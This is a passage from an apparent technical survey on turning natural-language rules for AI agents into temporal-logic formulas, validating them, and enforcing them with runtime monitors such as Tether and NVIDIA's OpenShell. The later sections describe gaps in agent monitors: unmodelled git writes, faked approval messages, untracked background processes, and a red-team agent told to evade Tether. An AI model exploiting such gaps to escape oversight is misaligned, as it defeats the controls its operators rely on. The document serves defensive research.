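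Scope came first in Quansah and Bonnah's results but not in these, probably because the tasks were different. Quansah and Bonnah supplied definitions of the propositions, so the remaining difficulty was mostly in the operators. Newcomb and Ochoa used sentences from real software documents and left the models to work out the propositions. A company translating its own policy would be closer to Newcomb and Ochoa's situation unless it first listed the propositions.

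### Sentences with more than one reading

Sometimes the sentence itself is the problem. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, give the example "signal READY holds", which has at least four plausible translations:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| READY | The signal is on now. |
| X READY | It is on at the next step. |
| G READY | It is on from now on. |
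| READY ↔ X READY | It keeps its present value, on or off, for one step. |

Their case study was the Arm AMBA AHB bus protocol, a set of rules for how the parts of a chip share a common set of wires. Its three modules are a controller, a worker and an arbiter. Each module's English description has between 268 and 643 words, and its correct formulas have between 351 and 490 symbols. At the time, this was the largest such translation anyone had done with language models.

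The SynthTL system used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to break each description into a tree of short phrases and to suggest up to three formulas for each phrase. A person accepted or corrected the suggestions, and an ordinary program assembled the pieces. With GPT-4, the person had to write a replacement formula for 58 of the 166 phrases because none of the suggestions was acceptable.

The number of ways to combine the suggestions ranged from about 83,000 to 9 × 10¹⁷, depending on the module and the model. Two options for each of 56 phrases are enough to give 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, combinations. The totals are a poor measure of ambiguity, although Mendoza and colleagues take them as evidence that even the protocol's carefully written English is highly ambiguous. For the same description of the controller, GPT-3.5 produced about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations and GPT-4 only 83,000, so most of that difference must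 come from the models. The totals also include plain mistakes and different ways of writing the same formula.

The case study offers better evidence about scope. For comparison, Mendoza and colleagues gave an earlier tool, nl2spec, correct formulas for the individual phrases and had a language model combine them. None of the six experiments produced a correct combined formula. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better, but the result shows that a translator can make mistakes when combining correct formulas.

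In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) call a requirement ambiguous if different experts would accept formulas with different meanings, and a formula erroneous if no expert would accept it. They asked three experts to list every reasonable reading of requirements from real projects. Some requirements had a single reading, but a requirement for a medical ventilator had 64. Another requirement states that exceeding certain sensor limits shall "latch an autopilot pullup". It doesn't specify when the pullup command must start or how long it must last. It is also unclear whether the requirement applies only when a limit is first exceeded or at every step while it remains exceeded.

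Small uncertainties like these multiply. The refund rule leaves at least three questions open:

- Can one approval cover several refunds on the same charge?
- Does the $500 limit apply to each refund or to the total refunded on a charge?
- Does an approval from an earlier session still count?

The three questions have two possible answers each, which gives eight formulas, all of them defensible. If the company never decided which one it meant, a better model can't work it out. A translator that returns a single formula makes the decision for the company, possibly without anybody realising there was a decision to make.

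Models tend to return a single formula even when a sentence has two readings. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tested them on sentences about what several agents can achieve, some of which could mean that the agents act either separately or together. Even after fine-tuning, the models most often merged the two readings into one formula or gave only one of them. "Two supervisors can approve a refund above $5,000" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that either supervisor can approve the refund alone or that both must approve it. If a company wanted two signatures and the translator chose the first reading, the formula would be too weak.

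### The same mistake every time

An agent conditioned end to end on language might accept an old approval on Monday and ask for a new one on Tuesday. If a formula treats old approvals incorrectly, the error applies to every old approval.

Any gain in consistency comes from fixing the formula in advance, since the model that translates a sentence is no more consistent than the one that follows it. When Newcomb and Ochoa had models translate the same requirement five times, between 37% and 67% of the pairs of formulas had the same structure, depending on the model. Some of the variation was harmless. GPT-5.2 was the least consistent model and the most accurate, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways. Still, a company that retranslates its whole policy after every revision could find that a rule nobody edited now has a different meaning.

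A fixed error is also easier to exploit. Once somebody discovers that a late approval satisfies G(r → F a), they can exploit it in every session. If interpretations vary between sessions, a customer whom the agent refuses can start a new one and hope for a more generous reading. A model may also misread a rule the same way nearly every time, and the company then has no formula to check for the error.

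Correcting one mistranslation can also help a system translate other sentences. In *Learning from Failures*, Xu, Feng and Miao (2024) had users correct wrong formulas, then added the corrections to the prompts for later translations. In a field new to the system, accuracy rose from 27% to 78%. The models were weaker than today's, but an improvement that large suggests that many errors were the same few mistakes repeated.

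## How can a wrong formula be caught before it is enforced?

Suppose a translator turns the refund rule into G(r → F a), which requires the approval after the refund instead of before it. The formula is grammatical, doesn't contradict itself, and allows some traces while forbidding others. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the formula with what the company meant. A program can't look up what the company meant, but it can catch some other mistakes with little effort and make the comparison easier for a person.

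### What a program can check by itself

| Check | What the program tests | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Does the formula obey the grammar? | G(r → O | G(r → F a) |
| Satisfiability | Does any trace satisfy it? | F r ∧ G ¬r | G ¬r |
| Triviality | Does any trace violate it? | F r ∨ G ¬r | F(r → O a) |
| Conflict | Can one trace satisfy all the rules? | G ¬r next to a rule F r | G(r → F a) |
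| Vacuity | Does the rule ever apply? | *r* tied to a retired tool | *a* tied to requests for approval |
| Inclusion | Does every trace that satisfies the formula also satisfy a trusted one? | G(r → F a), if the trusted formula is G(r → O a) | G ¬r |

These checks compare a formula with the grammar, other formulas or past sessions, but not with the English sentence, so a formula can pass all of them and still not mean what its author meant.

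The results are still useful as feedback to the model that wrote the formula. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for small open models that a company can run on its own machines. When a formula doesn't parse, the system sends the parser's error message back to the model, which tries again. On a set of 70 sentences, this raised the share of syntactically valid formulas from 15.7% to 42.8% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The share with the right meaning rose only from 5.7% to 7.1%, a gain of one sentence. Adding similar solved examples to the prompt, instead of sending back error messages, raised the valid share to 87.1% and the correct share to 38.5%.

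LTLGuard also looks for conflicts. Andresel and colleagues gave it three rules: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Together they become

**G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request**

No trace satisfies this formula. The checker can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a small part of the formula that is already contradictory, to show an engineer where to look. When Andresel and colleagues reworded the second rule as "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G ¬request, which forbids requests instead of grants. The checker again reported a conflict, but the translation had caused part of it. A conflict is therefore a reason to read both the rules and the formulas.

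Without the third rule, a trace with no requests satisfies the other two, and the mistranslation goes unnoticed. A company can check its own policy the same way by temporarily adding F r, "the agent issues a large refund at some point". If no trace satisfies the result, the policy forbids all large refunds.

This test won't reveal that *r* refers to a tool the agent no longer has, because *r* can be true in the logic whenever the test requires it. To find this, the company has to run the formula on recorded sessions and count how often *r* was true. One way to do this is to replay old tool calls, which Amazon's products allow.

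### Checking against a trusted rule

An inclusion check tests whether the new formula entails a trusted one, such as a company-wide safety rule. If it doesn't, the checker returns a counterexample trace. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes AutoSafeLTL, which uses these traces to repair formulas. One language model explains what went wrong in the trace, another rewrites the formula, and the checker tests it again, up to 25 times.

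Li and colleagues tested the system on 50 driving instructions generated by GPT. Only one first draft passed the check. They report that no final formula violated the safety rule, but the system withholds any formula that fails the check. It returned a formula for only 36 instructions. For the other 14, either the tools failed or no formula could satisfy both the instruction and the safety rule.

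Repairing a formula until it passes an inclusion check can remove part of the original instruction. In the paper's worked example, the driver should first go straight for 200 metres, and the first draft required this with F p. After three rounds of repair, the draft instead contained F p ∨ G ¬p, which every trace satisfies, so the formula no longer required the driver to go straight. Li and colleagues judged 88% of the final formulas consistent with their instructions, so this is not the usual outcome, but the inclusion check can't detect it.

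The example also shows that trusted formulas can be wrong. Under certain conditions, its safety rule requires the car to be arriving at its destination at every step, which is almost certainly not what was intended. The repaired formula, as printed, also fails the check, because a car that never turns or drives straight can satisfy the formula and still violate the safety rule. This may be a misprint, but it went unnoticed.

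### Comparing several translations

If four translations of an English sentence produce formulas with four different meanings, at most one can be the intended meaning. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreements as a reason to go back to the English sentence. It has two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each translate the sentence twice, once with a setting that makes the output predictable and once with one that varies it more.

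A program then converts each formula into an automaton. If Dᵢ is the set of traces that formula *i* accepts, the program computes

- Uᵢ = Dᵢ \ ⋃_{j≠i} Dⱼ, the traces that only formula *i* accepts, and
- Vᵢ = (⋃_{j≠i} Dⱼ) \ Dᵢ, the traces that formula *i* rejects but at least one other formula accepts.

The method picks a few short traces from each set, and LLM judges decide whether the sentence allows each one. Suppose only formula *i* accepts a trace in which a late approval follows a refund. If the judges decide that the sentence forbids this trace, the model that wrote that formula receives the trace and the judges' reasons and tries again. The loop ends when all the formulas are equivalent, or when several need few corrections and at least two of them nearly agree.

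The improvement over simple prompting was modest. Saha and colleagues compared NeuroSTAR with the same models without the loop, on six versions of four benchmarks. NeuroSTAR's accuracy ranged from 0.7 percentage points lower to 5.4 points higher. The paper's abstract reports gains of 8 to 18 points, but those are over an earlier system, on sentences from which the researchers had removed ambiguities.

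One test used 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words each. The models' first formulas were all equivalent for only a quarter of the sections, compared with 87% for a benchmark of short robot instructions. After the loop, the system settled on a formula for 107 sections, but one formula was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human reviewers examined a shortest trace that violated the formula, and in 89 cases (84%) they judged that it also violated the law. This check is a sensible minimum, but a formula can pass it and still be wrong about every other trace.

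All four formulas can also share the same mistake. No trace distinguishes them in that case, so the judges have nothing to assess and the loop stops at once. Saha and colleagues accepted this risk because their models agreed on a right formula much more often than on a wrong one. Agreement is less reassuring for a sentence that is easy to misread, such as "a refund requires approval".

### Deciding when to ask for help

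A translator could also ask a person when it is unsure, but it is hard to decide how unsure it should be before asking. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to calculate how much doubt is tolerable.

Their system builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step it asks a language model ten times for the next symbol and counts the answers. The threshold comes from a set of calibration sentences whose correct formulas are known:

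1. For each calibration sentence, two models go through the correct formula step by step. The system records the lowest share of answers that the right symbol ever received from either model. If that share was 0.3, the sentence gets a score of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
2. The system sorts the scores. If there are *D* sentences and the user accepts a failure rate of α, the threshold *q* is the *k*-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(D + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 200 sentences and α = 0.05, this is the 191st.
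3. For a new sentence, the system keeps every symbol whose share of the answers is at least 1 − q.

Suppose *q* is 0.7, so a symbol must appear in at least three of ten answers to be kept, and the system can use the operator O. The formula so far is "G(r →". The first model returns O six times and F four times, so both are kept. The system then queries the second model, which returns O nine times and F once. Only O is in both sets, so the system continues with it. If both symbols had survived, the system would have asked the user to choose between them. If the models had no symbol in common, translation would have stopped.

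The guarantee follows from a short argument. If the new sentence comes from the same source as the calibration sentences, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 201 scores. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%. In that case the right symbol survives at every step, either as the only option or as one of the options the user sees. If the user always recognises it,

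**P(the formula is correct) ≥ 1 − α**

This is an average over many sentences, and it gives no assurance about any particular formula.

The most demanding assumption is that new sentences come from the same source as those used for calibration. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on robot delivery tasks, then tested it on more delivery tasks and on unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages and greeting visitors.

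| Target | Correct, delivery tasks | User had to help | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | User had to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% of sentences | 79.5% | 3.5% of sentences |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the system's accuracy almost exactly matched its target, and it rarely asked users for help. Without the second model, users had to help with 30% to 36.5% of sentences. On unfamiliar tasks, about one formula in five was wrong at the 95% target, yet the system asked for help with only 3.5% of sentences. The two models were often confident in wrong answers. A company that calibrated such a system on its refund policy could not assume that the accuracy guarantee covered its new rules on data protection.

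Calibration also commits the system to one reading of an ambiguous sentence. In one task, the robot must avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a parcel. Depending on how one reads "while", the delivery can begin before the robot reaches street 4 or only afterwards. Sundarsingh and colleagues counted the first reading as correct. They point out that the guarantee no longer holds if a user intends the other reading, because this is in effect a change of source.

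In the same paper, 87.4% of the system's formulas were correct when it took the first model's most frequent answer at each step. A planner that went straight from the sentence to a plan, without any formula, succeeded on 88% of the same tasks. Translating into logic brought no advantage by itself, but it gave the researchers a sequence of small decisions that they could calibrate and, where necessary, hand to a person.

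### Showing which phrase became which formula

When a system does turn to a person, it has to show something that the person can judge. nl2spec, a tool from 2023 by Cosler and colleagues, shows the user a list of phrases from the sentence, each with the piece of formula that the model derived from it. For the refund rule, such a list might look like this:

| Phrase | Piece of formula |
|---|---|
| "a refund of more than $500" | r |
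| "a supervisor's approval" | a |
| "requires" | r → F a |

The user can correct the third piece, and the model then writes a new formula from the corrected list. The list also omits "for that charge", which a careful reader could notice more easily there than in the finished formula.

User corrections raised nl2spec's accuracy on 36 difficult sentences from 44.4% to 86.1% with Codex, an early OpenAI model, and from 33.3% to 58.3% with GPT-3.5, according to figures that Andresel and colleagues reproduce. Part of the difference came from better examples in the prompt, which alone raised accuracy to 58.3% with Codex and 47.2% with GPT-3.5. The user still has to know that F a is wrong and O a is right, and nl2spec doesn't indicate which sentences need attention, so someone has to go through all of them.

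### Asking about examples

A manager who can't read temporal logic can still say whether a particular session would have been acceptable. Suppose a translator has proposed two formulas:

- φ₁ = G(r → O a)
- φ₂ = G(r → F a)

A program looks for a trace that satisfies exactly one of the two formulas φ₁ and φ₂, that is, one that satisfies (φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂).

| Trace | φ₁ | φ₂ | Separates them? |
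|---|---|---|---|
| An order lookup and nothing else | accepts | accepts | no |
| A refund without approval | rejects | rejects | no |
| Approval, then refund | accepts | rejects | yes |
| Refund, then approval | rejects | accepts | yes |

The program picks the third trace and shows it to the manager in plain words: "First a supervisor approves a refund. Then the agent refunds $900. Is this allowed?" The manager says yes without having to see a formula, and the program discards φ₂.

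This doesn't prove that φ₁ is right. Both formulas let an approval for charge 17 cover a refund on charge 23, so no trace that separates them will test whether that should be allowed. Testing it would require a third candidate that tracks charges.

With more candidates, the choice of trace affects how many questions are needed. LTLTalk, an earlier system, compares two formulas at a time, so it may need *n* − 1 answers to choose among *n* formulas. The ARTEMIS system by Mendoza and colleagues looks for a trace that satisfies about half of the remaining formulas, so either answer eliminates about half of them and the number of questions grows roughly with log₂ *n*. In one example from the ARTEMIS paper, three answers are enough to choose among nine readings of "latch an autopilot pullup", where pairwise comparison could take eight. Each ARTEMIS question also covers only one part of a requirement,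 so the traces involve only about three variables on average.

Mendoza and colleagues report that ARTEMIS needed up to 10.83 times fewer traces than LTLTalk. On average it needed 1.74 times fewer, or 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates. LTLTalk needed 93 traces for the worst requirement, while ARTEMIS never needed more than 11. They also report 1.57 times higher accuracy than the best competing method, measured with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This measure counts a requirement as solved if any of ten proposed formulas is acceptable, so the improvement means that the list more often includes a good formula. ARTEMIS achieves this by first translating requirements into a restricted form of English with a fixed meaning.

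For 14% of the requirements, none of up to 1,000 candidate formulas was acceptable. The researchers added experts' formulas to the lists before counting traces. A company would not have these formulas, so its manager could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong one.

The "user" in the experiment was also a program that answered from an expert's formula and never made a mistake. A real manager will make mistakes, and when answers are used to halve the list, a single wrong one can eliminate the right formula. If each answer is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, three answers are all correct with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, and eleven with probability 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57. For an important rule, it would be worth asking a second person the same questions.

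### How well people read temporal logic

An expert could instead read the formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how reliable this is. After a first round to find good questions, the study surveyed a class of 57 students who had studied LTL, then 29 researchers who had worked with it, and finally 11 more students, who explained their reasoning aloud.

| Task | Students, written | Researchers | Students, aloud |
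|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

The formulas were short, and most concerned a panel with three coloured lights. People read formulas more accurately than they wrote them, which is encouraging for a company that has a model write its formulas and an expert check them. But models also make some of the same errors that people made when reading. Half of the first group of students and nine of the eleven in the last group read U as if it were W. They would probably have approved (¬r) U a as a translation of the refund rule, although that formula requires an approval in every session. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G.

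Even specialists can misread a formula. Any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies G(red) U ¬red, a formula that some students wrote, because "until" is satisfied as soon as its right-hand side is true. Greenman and colleagues nevertheless describe the formula as unsatisfiable.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave a harder task to 62 adults, most of them from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. Each saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag, with rules in signal temporal logic for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether the rules allowed a losing plan, or whether they allowed no plan at all.

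On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 possible cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid". They did well on the rules that guaranteed a win, but were more often wrong than right about rules that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. People who knew more formal methods did somewhat better, but tended to be overconfident.

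A company that checks its formulas faces a similar danger, since a formula that allows a forbidden refund is like a set of game rules that allows a loss. The comparison is inexact because participants had to work out the consequences of the rules in a game, which is harder than comparing a formula with a sentence, and most had no training. But a reviewer who expects the formula to be right will probably also lean towards approving it.

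### Formulas, paraphrases or examples

A company could avoid reading the notation by having a program translate the formula back into English and comparing the result with the original rule. Siu and colleagues tested a similar approach by showing some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. This suggests that the symbols were not the main obstacle, although the English text followed them closely and a more natural paraphrase might have helped.

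Natural paraphrases can restore the ambiguity that the formula removed. Greenman and colleagues note that a person can turn "Red U Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" without showing any understanding of U. Similarly, (¬r) U a and (¬r) W a both become "no large refund until an approval arrives", so a reviewer who compares this paraphrase with the company's rule will approve either formula. A useful paraphrase of the U formula has to state its consequence: "An approval must arrive in every session, even if nobody asks for a refund."

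Examples show the reviewer that consequence directly. Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a given trace satisfied a given formula, and 82 of 728 answers (11%) showed one of the misconceptions they were tracking. That task still requires reading the formula, whereas a manager who judges examples only has to know the company's policy. Judging examples should be easier, as Mendoza and colleagues argue, but they used a simulated user, so their results don't measure how much easier it is for people. Examples also have limited coverage, because each one tests a single trace, while a formula accepts or rejects infinitely many.

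A few well-chosen examples can still cover the likely mistakes. For the refund rule, five go a long way:

| Example | Correct verdict | Wrong formulas that give the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for charge 17, then a refund on 17 | allowed | G(r → F a), G ¬r |
| Refund on 17, then approval for 17 | violation | G(r → F a), F(r → O a) |
| An order lookup and nothing else | allowed | (¬r) U a |
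| An order lookup, then a refund without approval | violation | r → O a, (G r) → O a |
| Approval for charge 17, then a refund on 23 | violation | G(r → O a), without "for that charge" |

The company can write these examples before anyone translates the rule, so the translator's mistakes don't influence them. It can rerun them whenever somebody retranslates the policy or changes a tool. If the examples consist of actual tool calls instead of *r* and *a*, they also test the grounding.

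Writing examples also forces the company to settle questions the rule leaves open, such as whether one approval covers two refunds on the same charge, because nobody can fill in an example's verdict until the company has decided.

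## What does enforcing or checking a formula guarantee?

Once a company has chosen a formula, software can use it in three ways. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies the formula. A model checker tests whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies it. A monitor checks each action against it just before the agent carries the action out. All three can start by converting the formula into an automaton.

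### The refund rule as an automaton

The automaton for G(r → O a) has to remember only whether an approval has arrived and whether the agent has already broken the rule. Three states are enough. Each row of the table shows where the automaton goes next from one state:

| Current state | Neither event | Approval arrives | Large refund without an approval at the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval yet (start) | no approval yet | approved | violated |
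| Approved | approved | approved | approved |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

A trace satisfies the formula if the automaton finishes in "no approval yet" or "approved". Suppose a customer wants $900 back and the agent tries to pay too early:

| Proposed action | State before | State it leads to | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | no approval yet | no approval yet | allows |
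| Refund $900 | no approval yet | violated | blocks |
| Ask a supervisor, who approves | no approval yet | approved | allows |
| Refund $900 | approved | approved | allows |

After the blocked refund, the state is still "no approval yet", because the refund never happened. In Xiao and colleagues' system, the monitor removes a rejected call from its trace and sends the agent a message stating which rule the call would have broken and what to do first. The monitor lets the request for approval through, but sets *a* to true only when the supervisor's answer comes back.

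The two refund calls are identical, but the monitor treats them differently because the state has changed. The state holds all the information about the past that the monitor needs, so checks don't require reprocessing the conversation, and a check late in a long session takes no more computation than an early one.

### Planning and model checking

A planner also needs a model of the world, which lists the possible situations and the actions that lead from one to another. In a small model, the refund is either pending or paid, and the agent can ask for approval or pay. The planner pairs each situation with a state of the automaton and starts from (pending, no approval yet). Paying leads to (paid, violated), which the planner discards. Asking leads to (pending, approved), and paying from there leads to (paid, approved), so the plan is to ask and then pay.

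This plan works only because, in the model, the supervisor always says yes. If the model includes refusals, no plan can guarantee the refund. The planner can at best produce a strategy of asking the supervisor, then paying if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no.

A model checker explores the same pairs but follows every path instead of searching for a good one. If a path reaches "violated", the checker reports it as a counterexample. If no path does, every behaviour in the model satisfies the rule, however long it runs, because traces of any length pass through the same finite set of pairs. The number of pairs can become a problem, though. A system described by 30 yes-or-no facts can have 2³⁰ situations, more than a billion. Model checkers therefore often process large sets of situations together or work on a simplified model.

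Nobody has an accurate model of this kind for a language model. For safety properties, engineers can avoid the problem by assuming that the agent may attempt any action at any time. The model's traces then include all of the real agent's traces, so a rule that holds for every trace of the model also holds for the agent. When the model contains only the refund agent, the checker immediately finds a counterexample, because the agent may pay first. When the monitor is added, no path reaches "violated".

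The same assumption can't establish that a customer eventually gets an email, because an agent that may do anything may also do nothing.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished trace

While a session is running, a monitor has to judge a trace that may still grow. Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts from the research on runtime verification:

- **Permanently satisfied:** the trace satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
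- **Currently satisfied:** the trace satisfies the formula, but some continuation violates it.
- **Currently violated:** the trace violates the formula, but some continuation satisfies it.
- **Permanently violated:** the trace violates the formula, and so does every continuation.

Here are the verdicts for the refund rule and for "every large refund must be followed by an email" during one session:

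| After this step | G(r → O a) | G(r → F e) |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| Approval | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| Large refund | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
| Email | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |

If the refund had come before the approval, the refund rule would have been permanently violated. The email rule can never be permanently violated, because it is a liveness property, nor can it be permanently satisfied, because the agent can always issue another refund.

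A monitor should block an action only if the action would make the verdict "permanently violated". If it also blocked actions that lead to "currently violated", it would block every large refund under the email rule, because each one leaves an email still to be sent. The monitor therefore has to allow the refund and wait for the email. Before the session closes, the monitor of Xiao and colleagues lists the outstanding obligations and prompts the agent to fulfil them.

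### What a monitor cannot force

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that this limit applies to every mechanism that watches a program and stops it when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism can base its decisions only on what has happened so far. It can't let the program reach a point where the trace so far violates the policy, even if some continuation would satisfy it, because the program might stop there. It also has to reject every bad execution after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties can be enforced under these two conditions.

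In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid a seller. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop acting. Similarly, after a large refund, a company could forbid its agent from doing anything except send the email, but the agent could still end the session without sending it.

A deadline turns the email rule into a safety property, but the rule may still be unenforceable. Schneider points out that a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. It therefore can't enforce a rule that the email be sent within an hour. If the email is due within five actions and hasn't been sent after four, the monitor can refuse any fifth action other than the email.

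*More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can also insert actions or suppress single actions without ending the program. Such a monitor could send the email itself if it were a standard receipt, but not if it had to answer the customer's questions, because a language model would have to write that reply.

Some rules concern more than one session. Checking "The refund must not depend on the customer's postcode" requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done for a customer who lived elsewhere, but a monitor records only what the agent did. Schneider makes this point about information flow in general, and notes that monitors can enforce a stricter policy instead. Here, a stricter policy could be for the company to keep the postcode from the agent.

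### The guarantee and its premises

For a safety property, a monitor gives a conditional guarantee. No session will violate the company's rule if all of the following are true:

1. The formula expresses the rule that the company meant.
2. Every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect.
3. The monitor receives truthful reports of events.
4. The program that tests the propositions gets them right.
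5. The monitor has no bugs, and the agent can't tamper with it.

Planning and model checking also require an accurate model of the world. A planner's guarantee also depends on the agent carrying out the plan as written.

Logic shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. People have to check that the formula means what was intended, by methods such as judging example sessions. The other premises depend on how engineers build the system, and some are much easier to ensure than others.

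**Coverage.** Schneider warned that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Listing them all is fairly easy for a refund agent that can act only through six documented tools, but much harder for an agent that can run its own programs. One precaution is to keep passwords and access keys away from the agent. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, a supervisor outside the agent's workspace checks outgoing requests and adds the real credentials only after a request has passed. An agent that got around the supervisor would lack the credentials to log in.

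**Truthful reports.** If the monitor treats any message containing "approved" as an approval, a customer can fake one by typing the word. A safer design would have the approval system report the event directly, through a channel that neither the agent nor the customer can write to. Xiao and colleagues let a company write some of its assumptions as formulas, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. The monitor checks the assumption alongside the rule and reports which failed. It can only detect failures that show up in the trace, so a false approval that looks genuine would still get through.

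**A correct monitor.** The three-state automaton is small enough to check by hand, but larger formulas can produce very large automata. To avoid building them in full, Xiao and colleagues' monitor keeps a formula for what remains to be satisfied, simplifies it after each event, and reports a permanent violation when it simplifies to "false". They acknowledge that this report can come later than it should. Suppose a badly written rule requires an email after each refund and also forbids one. The violation is permanent as soon as the refund goes through, but the remaining formula, F e ∧ G ¬e, may not simplify to "false" immediately. The monitor would then allow the refund.

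### Tether, a monitor with a verified core

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Tether* and proved properties of the monitor's decisions. Their Google DeepMind system supervises agents that type commands into a Linux terminal. Covering everything these agents do is difficult because a single command can run a script that reads files and contacts servers, and the command's text may not show this.

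Tether therefore tries out each command before allowing it to have any effect:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, so no real file changes.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, connect to a server and so on. A proxy holds back outgoing network requests.
3. It translates these records into abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". There are eleven kinds.
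4. A policy engine checks the actions. If it allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The policies depend on what happened earlier, although they are not temporal logic formulas. The engine gives each file a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and the label follows the data. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report has become Sensitive. The labels keep track of earlier events, as the states do in the refund automaton. The report would still become Sensitive if the agent passed the inventory through several temporary files first.

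Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean 4, a language for both programs and proofs, in which a small trusted program checks every proof. They proved, for instance, that adding a permissive rule can't override a denial and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the policy they used in their tests, including that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context if it wasn't there at the start, and that no data reaches a server on the blocklist.

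These results hold for sequences of abstract actions of any length. The proofs use induction, which also works for the refund rule. The claim is that if a large refund has gone through, an approval has arrived. This is true at the start, because there have been no refunds. If it is true after some number of steps, it is still true after the next action the monitor allows, because an action that isn't a large refund can't make it false, and the monitor allows a large refund only if an approval is on record. The claim therefore holds after every step.

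Sistla and colleagues used a language model to find their proofs. Nobody has to trust the model, because Lean rejects any incorrect proof.

The proofs take the abstract actions as given, so they don't show that Tether derives them correctly from the system calls. If Tether misses a copy, the engine will correctly apply the policy to the wrong labels. The guarantee also relies on the operating system, the tracing software, the proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime.

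Sistla and colleagues tested the translation step instead of proving it correct. A program generated random chains of file operations whose correct abstract actions were known. It carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, such as an ordinary copy command or a transfer inside the operating system's kernel, and compared Tether's decisions and labels with the correct ones. In a separate test, the researchers told an agent to get past the monitor. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed the gaps.

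When Tether can't determine whether data moved, it assumes that it did. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file gets the first one's label even if the script copied nothing. This makes a missed leak less likely but blocks some harmless work. For example, an agent that searches every file on a computer for a word will open secret files, and Tether treats the agent as having read them.

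In recorded sessions from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. But the test included only sessions in which Tether could observe and model every action, so it didn't measure how often Tether can do this. The researchers had also used benchmark traces to refine the policy, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Sistla and colleagues looked separately at sessions outside that group. Some involved databases or programs that ran in the background. Tether can block these activities but can't yet follow the data through them. Other sessions contained attacks that break no rule about where data goes, such as putting malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. According to the paper, no formal monitor can stop these attacks without also preventing useful work.

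### NVIDIA's proofs about permissions

OpenShell's *policy prover* checks an agent's permissions before the agent acts. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that permission review does not scale to agents. An agent that works for days may need new permissions many times, and somebody has to decide whether each change is acceptable. Watson's account builds on earlier work at AWS that proved properties of access policies for cloud servers and storage.

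The prover runs an inclusion check on permissions, testing whether a new policy stays within limits that an operator has set. A solver searches for a request *x* such that

**new policy allows x ∧ limits forbid x**

If there is none, the new policy stays within the limits for every request that the model covers, including requests nobody thought to test.

NVIDIA describes the prover as checking "modeled permissions", so its result doesn't cover permissions missing from the model. Suppose a policy is meant to give an agent read-only access to a code repository by blocking write requests to the repository's web interface. The agent may still be able to upload changes with the `git` program, which doesn't use that interface. If the model leaves out `git`, a prover can correctly report that the modelled permissions include no way to write, even though the agent has one.

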